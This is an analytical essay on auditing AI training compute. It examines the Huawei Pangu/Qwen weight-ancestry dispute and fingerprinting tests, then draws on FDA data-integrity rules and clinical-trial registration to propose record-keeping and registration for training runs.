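On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI published an analysis alleging that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. The accompanying paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), argued that Huawei had used upcycling, which means starting a larger mixture-of-experts model from a smaller model's weights and training it further. If so, Pangu's ancestral compute would include the compute used to train Qwen2.5-14B, in addition to the compute for the 13 trillion training tokens Huawei reported.

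Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in four attention matrices in every layer. This gave each model four curves with one point per layer, and they rescaled and compared these curves. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed similar in a Qwen model that Alibaba was known to have upcycled.

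According to zhangxinyue (2025), the analysis also cited a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code. The notice is evidence of shared code, but a developer can reuse code without reusing any weights.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on July 5, saying the model was not "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The lab acknowledged that it had referenced other open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*).

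The main technical weakness of the allegation is that Yoon and colleagues gave no threshold for a match and no false-positive rate. Zhang and Goldstein make a similar criticism of most ancestry tests, which produce a similarity score that someone still has to calibrate. The contrast with the comparison models is also less clear than the average suggests. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, close to 0.927, though some of those models may be related to each other. In *LLM-Fingerprint*, a re-upload of the deleted analysis, sweetsky123 concedes that one or two kinds of overlap can be coincidence but argues that Pangu and Qwen had too many.

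In a benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein later reported, the method detected 99.2 percent of related pairs with the threshold set to allow 1 percent false positives. But the benchmark includes no models made by enlarging smaller ones, the kind of derivation that Yoon and colleagues alleged.

The similarity was good reason to investigate, but nobody appears to have publicly settled the question. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute. In February 2026, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu's origin as unclear. Huawei could have provided much stronger evidence by releasing the random seed and its earliest checkpoints for outsiders to check.

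### Using an ancestry test in a compute audit

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 70 billion weights from scratch on 10 trillion tokens. The formula 6ND gives 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An ancestry test then matches the model to an open model of the same size, trained on 15 trillion tokens and published a year before the developer's run began. The open model's training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer started from the finished open model, the two runs total 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 2.5 times the declared figure and above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

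The test alone can't establish that total. If the open model's publisher had also released a checkpoint from the 12-trillion-token mark, the developer might have started there instead. The inherited training would then be 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the total 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. The developer's model would probably match the open one in both cases, but the auditor could find out which checkpoint the developer used by re-running the first segment of the developer's run from each candidate.

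An undeclared parent may also be one of the developer's own unreleased models, which no public database contains. An auditor could ask the developer to store a fingerprint of every large model it trains. Each fingerprint takes about 1.5 megabytes in modelDNA's format. The auditor would still have to confirm that the fingerprints came from the real weights.

A developer might also try to remove the traces. Thakur and Khoury altered a small network until its score fell to the level of an independent model, which increased its error by only 1.5 percent. Pushing the score reliably below that level increased the error by 12 percent. They did not try this on a large language model, so the loss in performance from hiding its parent is unknown.

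Weight tests can't detect some of the compute used to develop a model. If the model learned only from a teacher's outputs, its weights don't reveal the teacher or how much private text the teacher generated for it. They also don't reveal sibling models that were trained and discarded.

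## Pharmaceutical data-integrity rules as a model for training records

Hashes, re-runs and weight tests all miss a training run that the developer discarded and never mentioned. Drug regulators have faced a similar problem for decades, because a laboratory that gets an unwelcome test result can throw it away, repeat the test and report only the second. Their rules require laboratories to keep every result, and much of this approach could apply to training runs.

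### Testing until a batch passes

A drug manufacturer makes tablets in batches and tests samples from each batch before selling it. Suppose the tablets must contain 90 to 110 percent of the labeled dose, but one batch contains only 89 percent. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of one percentage point, a single test will pass this bad batch about 16 percent of the time. If the laboratory repeats the test up to five times and stops at the first pass, the chance rises to 58 percent. With up to ten tests, it is 82 percent. The laboratory can pass the batch this way without falsifying any measurement, by leaving out the failed tests.

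Regulators call this testing into compliance. The US Food and Drug Administration prohibits it, as its *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains. CGMP, or current good manufacturing practice, is the set of minimum standards for making drugs.

The best-known court case on the subject is *United States v. Barr Laboratories*, which the US District Court for the District of New Jersey decided in 1993. Barr made 60 drug products, and FDA inspectors had criticized its testing for years before the government sued. If a chemical test gave a result outside the limits and the laboratory couldn't find the cause, two more analysts tested the same sample. If both new results passed and the average of all three did too, Barr released the batch. Results of 89, 91 and 91 average 90.3, so Barr would release a batch with a lower limit of 90.

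Judge Alfred Wolin rejected this procedure because the amount of retesting should depend on the history of the product and the batch. He also rejected the government's view that a single unexplained failing result condemns a batch. Under his ruling, a company must start investigating before it retests, record each step, and finish within 30 business days. It must stop retesting at a point it set in advance. When it later uses its test data to show that a manufacturing process is reliable, it can leave out a failing result only if an investigation traced the result to a mistake by an analyst or operator, so an unexplained failure stays in the data even if every retest passed.

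The part of the ruling most relevant to training runs concerns the omission of whole batches. Barr had used its past production to show that its processes worked, and the government accused it of omitting failed batches. Wolin held that "the default is inclusion", so a company must explain every gap in the chronological series. It may leave out a batch made by an outdated process, for instance, but it must document why.

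Wolin ordered Barr to stop distributing 24 products until it completed new studies of how it made them, and to do such studies for 15 others. He also ordered the recall of several batches. He refused to close the company temporarily because it had already improved a great deal, although he thought the threat of the lawsuit had prompted this. A later order required Barr to tell FDA about every failing result for products it brought back, according to Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Out-of-Spec Test Results for All Reintroduced Products Must Be Reported*. FDA also wrote parts of the ruling into its guide for laboratory inspections, according to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*.

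### Two warning letters from 2026

Some laboratories still leave failing results out of their records. Shimoga Chemicals, an Indian company, made the active ingredient clomiphene citrate for pharmacies in the United States. It tested the ingredient by liquid chromatography, in which a machine separates an injected sample into its components and measures them. According to FDA's *Shimoga Chemicals* (2026), a warning letter sent in July, inspectors found that several injections were missing from the batch records. One had given a failing result, but the record for that batch contained only the result of another injection. The company had sold the batch in the United States.

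The company's quality unit, the staff responsible for approving or rejecting batches, had never reviewed the electronic data. An auditor does this kind of review when comparing a cluster's scheduler log with the experiment tracker. Shimoga had also not documented any investigation of failing results for at least two years, although inspectors found several events that should have led to one. A large training run whose log shows no failures deserves similar suspicion.

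In April, FDA (2026) sent a warning letter to another company, Ava Inc. Staff there shared one username and password for the chromatography equipment, and analysts could change or delete data. Inspectors found deleted test sequences in the computer's recycle bin. The company replied that an employee had broken its procedures and that a software update had let users bypass the access restrictions.

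An older FDA warning letter describes a case even closer to an unrecorded training run. According to an excerpt reposted by the software vendor Ofni Systems, FDA found that analysts saved chromatography data in a folder named "Test", where they could delete it. The folder had no audit trail (a log of who created, changed or deleted each file), so the company couldn't establish what the analysts had injected, who had done it or when the files disappeared. An AI developer could have the same problem if nobody logs the runs on a shared debugging account.

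### What the rules require

Regulators and companies often summarize good record-keeping as ALCOA+. ALCOA is an acronym for the five principles used in FDA's guidance, and the plus sign stands for four more.

| Principle | Meaning | Example for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record shows who did the work | The name of the person or AI agent that launched the run |
| Legible | Others can read and understand it | A log format that an auditor can open, with every field explained |
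| Contemporaneous | Staff or software made it when the work happened | An entry created at launch |
| Original | It is the first recording or a true copy | The error at every step, not a picture of the curve |
| Accurate | It describes what happened | GPU-hours that match the scheduler |
| Complete | It includes repeated and failed work | Launches that crashed within minutes |
| Consistent | Dates and sequence agree throughout | Checkpoint times that fall within the job's start and end times |
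| Enduring | It lasts as long as the rules require | Storage that routine cleanups don't touch |
| Available | Reviewers can retrieve it when they need it | An index that leads from the released model to its runs |

Several US regulations put these principles into law. Section 211.194 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires laboratory records to include "complete data derived from all tests" needed to show that a drug meets its standards, and a second person must review the records. Part 11 of the same title requires electronic records to have secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails. Changes to a record must not hide earlier entries, and companies must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record.

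FDA's 2018 guidance explains how the agency applies these rules. A company needs a documented scientific justification to invalidate a result, and the original result remains in the batch record along with the investigation report. Laboratories should save chromatography data after each injection, including aborted ones. A computer system's administrators should be independent of the people responsible for its contents. The guidance is not binding, though many of the regulations it cites are.

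FDA has separate guidance on out-of-specification results, which are test results outside a drug's limits. The laboratory first looks for its own errors, preferably while it still has the original test solutions. If it finds none, a wider investigation covers production and may include retests, up to a maximum number set in advance.

*FDA's New Data Integrity Guidance* (Unger) reports that the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) finalized its data-integrity guidance in March 2018. The guidance covers clinical trials and safety studies as well as manufacturing. A company may exclude data only if it can show scientifically that the data don't represent what it was measuring, and it must keep the excluded data in a form that lets a reviewer judge the decision to exclude them. Ordinary users must not be able to switch off an audit trail, and if an administrator does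 so, the system should record it.

The European Union is revising Chapter 4 (on documentation) and Annex 11 (on computer systems) of its manufacturing guide. The drafts came out on July 7, 2025, and were open for public comment until October 7, according to *Drafts of EU GMP Guideline Annex 11, Annex 22 and Chapter 4*. GMP Insiders' *2025 EU GMP Draft Updates* describes data integrity as one of the priorities behind the revision. By April 2026, regulators had finished reviewing the comments on Chapter 4 but still had about 2,900 on Annex 11 to review, according to *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026). The European Medicines Agency planned to send the European Commission a final text of Chapter 4 by the end of 2026, according to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*. Neither revision appears to have been adopted yet.

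### Equivalent rules for training runs

Most of these rules have a fairly direct equivalent for training records:

| Rule for drug laboratories | Equivalent for an AI developer | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Named users, with no shared logins for changing data | Every person and AI agent launches jobs under its own identity | Runs that nobody can explain |
| Entries made at the time of the work | The launch software creates the record before training starts | Records written once the team knows which runs succeeded |
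| Audit trails that users cannot switch off | Staff outside the training team administer the tracker and the scheduler | Deleted runs and rewritten histories |
| A written reason before invalidating a result | A dated explanation, with evidence, before anyone labels a run as failed | Labels changed when a model approaches a compute threshold |
| Retention of invalidated results | Settings, error curves, job identifiers, GPU-hours and checkpoint hashes kept for failed runs | Totals that cover only successful runs |
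| Review by a separate quality unit | Reviewers outside the training team compare the tracker with the scheduler before release | Teams that approve their own records |
| Numbered forms, all accounted for | Run numbers issued in sequence and checked before release | Missing runs |

The last rule is especially useful for checking that records are complete. The FDA recommends bound notebooks with numbered pages because a missing page is easy to notice, and suggests issuing numbered forms and accounting for all of them. If a cluster's scheduler rejected any job without a run number, a developer would have to explain a missing run 17. Because users can delete runs from common experiment trackers, the developer should store the list of issued numbers elsewhere.

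FDA also warns companies against using real samples in "test" or "preparation" runs to disguise testing into compliance, the practice of repeating tests until one passes. A developer could label a serious training attempt as debugging in the same way. The rule for training records should therefore cover every job above a certain size, whatever its label.

The drug rule against repeating a test until it passes doesn't carry over to training runs. Such retesting is misconduct because it hides evidence about the batch, but repeating a training run until it works is a normal way to build a model. Developers should be free to discard as many runs as they like, provided that they record them. A drug company with a good reason to invalidate a test result can also ignore that result when deciding whether to release the batch. A developer who abandons a run for a good reason has still used the GPU-hours,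 and the reason alone doesn't settle whether they count toward the model's compute.

### An abandoned run

To see how these rules would work, suppose a developer starts run 17 on 2,048 chips. After 12 days, at step 60,000, the prediction error jumps and doesn't come back down. The engineers restart twice from the checkpoint at step 55,000. Each attempt lasts a day and fails in the same way, so they abandon the run and start run 18 with a modified design.

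Run 17 took 589,824 GPU-hours up to the jump, and the two rescue attempts took another 98,304, for a total of 688,128. If each GPU-hour provides 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, as in the earlier hypothetical project, that is about 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Before starting a training run, the developer would record the run number, the person responsible, the random seed or parent checkpoint, the dataset, the planned length and the conditions for stopping. During the run, software would log every job, the error at every step, each restart and the hash of each checkpoint. If the run failed, the engineers would have to investigate the failure before closing the record.

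Wolin's ruling distinguishes three causes of a failing result, and each has a counterpart in model training. The first is a laboratory error, such as a bug in the logging software that records a false jump. The second is a mistake or malfunction during production, such as a corrupted data file or a faulty chip. The third is a fault in the process itself, such as a learning rate that is too high for the design. A fault in the process may affect other runs with the same settings, so engineers would need to check those runs, just as the court required companies to examine other batches made in the same way. The report on run 17 would state the cause, the evidence for it, any other runs affected and who approved the decision to stop. If the engineers never found the cause, they would have to record that.

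An inspector could then ask:

- Do the scheduler's records for run 17 add up to 688,128 GPU-hours?
- Did the engineers write their explanation before they knew whether run 18 would succeed?
- Who could have changed or deleted the records, and did anyone do so?
- Did run 17 produce any data that a later model learned from?
- Did any later run load one of its checkpoints?

Suppose the developer describes run 18 as a fresh start, but its log begins at step 40,001, and the inspector finds that it loaded run 17's checkpoint from step 40,000. The first eight days of run 17, or 393,216 GPU-hours, are then part of the released model's ancestral compute, and only the remaining 294,912 GPU-hours of run 17 were discarded. The developer's compute total would be wrong even if the engineers had correctly explained why run 17 failed.

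### What AI law makes developers keep

The EU's AI Act requires much less detail. Under Annex XI, the technical documentation for a general-purpose model has to include the computational resources used for training, the training time, the main design choices and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice provides a model documentation form on which developers also state how they measured the training compute. Signatories agree to keep earlier versions of this documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market and to protect it against unintended changes.

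Ten years is longer than US drug manufacturers usually have to keep their batch records. The minimum is one year after the batch's expiration date, or about four years for a tablet with a three-year shelf life. But drug manufacturers have to keep the underlying test data, while the EU's form contains a description of the model and its training. Neither Annex XI nor the form requires developers to list abandoned runs, log every deletion or record why a run failed. If run 18 had really started from random weights, the developer could complete the form without mentioning run 17.

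The Code does contain something like a quality unit. Its Commitment 8 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and risk assurance, as DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, explains in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Providers must also give these people enough staff, money, computing resources and access to information. The commitment is about managing systemic risk, so it does not by itself require anyone to check training logs. A developer could still give its risk assurance staff that task without creating a new department.

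Staff who do this work would have to understand how models are trained. In the Barr case, the court had little confidence in the company's decision to let an employee with no scientific background give final approval to failure investigations.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Manufacturing rules work best when a product has a specification and a standard test. A tablet, for example, can be tested to see whether it contains at least 90 percent of its labeled dose. Most training runs have no such limit, and a run that one team calls a failure may give another team a useful starting checkpoint. Developers could make failure easier to judge by writing down, before a large run starts, the conditions for stopping it, but that isn't practical for every small experiment.

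The drug rules also don't cover all research. The US rules on good laboratory practice apply to safety studies done before human trials, and section 58.3 of Title 21 exempts basic exploratory studies that test whether a substance has any potential use. An AI developer would have good grounds to ask for a similar exemption for ablations and small trials, and the Commission already leaves exploratory research out of its compute count when developers take only lessons from it. But the border is harder to draw in AI because an exploratory checkpoint can become part of a released model when someone loads it into another run, whereas a chemist's exploratory sample doesn't normally end up in the tablets on sale.

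It would therefore be safer to let developers leave exploratory runs out of the compute total but still require a short record of each one. An inspector could then confirm that no later run loaded weights from an exploratory run. If exploratory runs were completely exempt from record-keeping, the inspector might have nothing to check.

Drug inspectors have the legal power to enter factories, examine records and copy electronic data. FDA treats an email authorizing a batch's release as a record it may review. Its guide to laboratory inspections tells inspectors to compare raw test data with the data the company submitted. The AI Act gives the Commission enforcement powers, but it does not establish routine inspections of AI developers like those of drug factories. Detailed records would be less useful if the regulator saw only a developer's summary of them.

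Drug companies also face more severe consequences for violations. Shimoga recalled its product in May 2026, and in June FDA placed all its drugs on an import alert, which lets the agency stop them at the border. FDA also told the company to commission an independent review of three years of invalidated results, interview current and former employees, and have a consultant audit it every year for at least two years. An AI regulator that found one omitted run could adapt these demands and require an outside review of every run the developer had labeled as discarded in the past three years.

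### Whether the rules work

*FDA finds data integrity problems in recent warning letters* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that two of the four warning letters FDA published on March 25, 2025 cited data-integrity problems. In 2018, FDA reported that it was finding such violations increasingly often. The rules have not ended these violations, but the figures don't show whether they have become more or less common, because inspectors choose which sites to visit and may find more violations by looking harder.

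The Barr case is some evidence that enforcement can change how a company keeps records. Barr had once recorded some test data on scrap paper, and some of its batch records had contained only averages. By October 1991, after repeated inspections, an expert witness found its laboratory records comprehensive and complete. But the expert was testifying for Barr, and this is a single company that was under intense pressure. The case also suggests that written rules were not enough by themselves, since Barr's problems had persisted through at least four years of FDA criticism.

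The rules have a more certain benefit for auditors. Because a company must keep every result, deleting a failed test is itself a violation. The company can't excuse the deletion as ordinary housekeeping, and an inspector doesn't have to prove that the missing result would have changed the decision. The same would be true of a deleted training run if developers had to keep records of every run.

The main objection to applying such rules to AI research is the burden of record-keeping. The logs behind the speech model Moshi contain 3,534 runs, and spending five minutes writing about each would take about 295 hours, or nearly two months of one person's working time. The extra paperwork might also lead researchers to try fewer ideas, and a developer's lawyers might discourage engineers from writing candidly about mistakes.

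Software could do most of the recording, and engineers would only need to explain the large failures. The court in the Barr case similarly accepted a short laboratory review for a single failing result but required a full investigation for more serious problems. For Moshi, full reports on the four largest failed runs and a one-line reason for each of the others would be manageable.

The concern that record-keeping rules discourage candor is harder to answer. The government also criticized Barr for destroying the minutes of its internal quality meetings, but the court found that the rules did not cover them. A rule for AI developers could exempt notes from similar discussions while requiring developers to keep the measurements and the official reason for each decision. Auditors would lose some useful evidence, since informal notes are often the only explanation of a rollback.

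### Registering large runs in advance

Laboratory rules govern records inside a company. Medical researchers also guard against missing results by announcing a study before anyone knows how it will turn out. Many companies and researchers used to leave unfavorable clinical trials unpublished, so doctors saw mainly the successes. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to enter a trial in a public registry before enrolling the first patient if they want to publish the results. Since 2007, US law has also required registration of many trials, and often the reporting of their results. Because the registries are public, anyone can look for trials whose results were never reported.

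Registering training runs the way researchers register clinical trials would add two useful features to the time-stamped launch records described earlier. Clinical trial registries keep the history of changes to each entry, so a researcher can't quietly change a trial's main goal, and they set deadlines for reporting results. A training registry could likewise require developers to report, within 30 days of a run's end, how much compute the run used, which checkpoints they kept and whether any other run had loaded them.

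Registering every small experiment would be excessive, but a minimum run size would exclude most runs and still cover most of the compute. With a minimum of about one GPU-month, Moshi's developer would have had to register roughly one run in eight, not counting the Helium language model. The minimum would have to apply to whole chains of runs, so that a developer couldn't avoid registration by splitting a large run.

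Most developers would object to a public registry, so a regulator might keep the entries confidential or publish only their hashes until the model is released. If the entries were confidential, outsiders could not search for missing results themselves, as they can in clinical registries.

Registration is also easier to enforce for clinical trials than for training runs. A trial needs patients, doctors and usually an ethics committee, so many people outside the company know about it. A training run may be known only to the developer's staff and, if the developer rents its chips, to a cloud company, so a regulator would still have to compare the registry with each cluster's total chip-hours to find unregistered runs.
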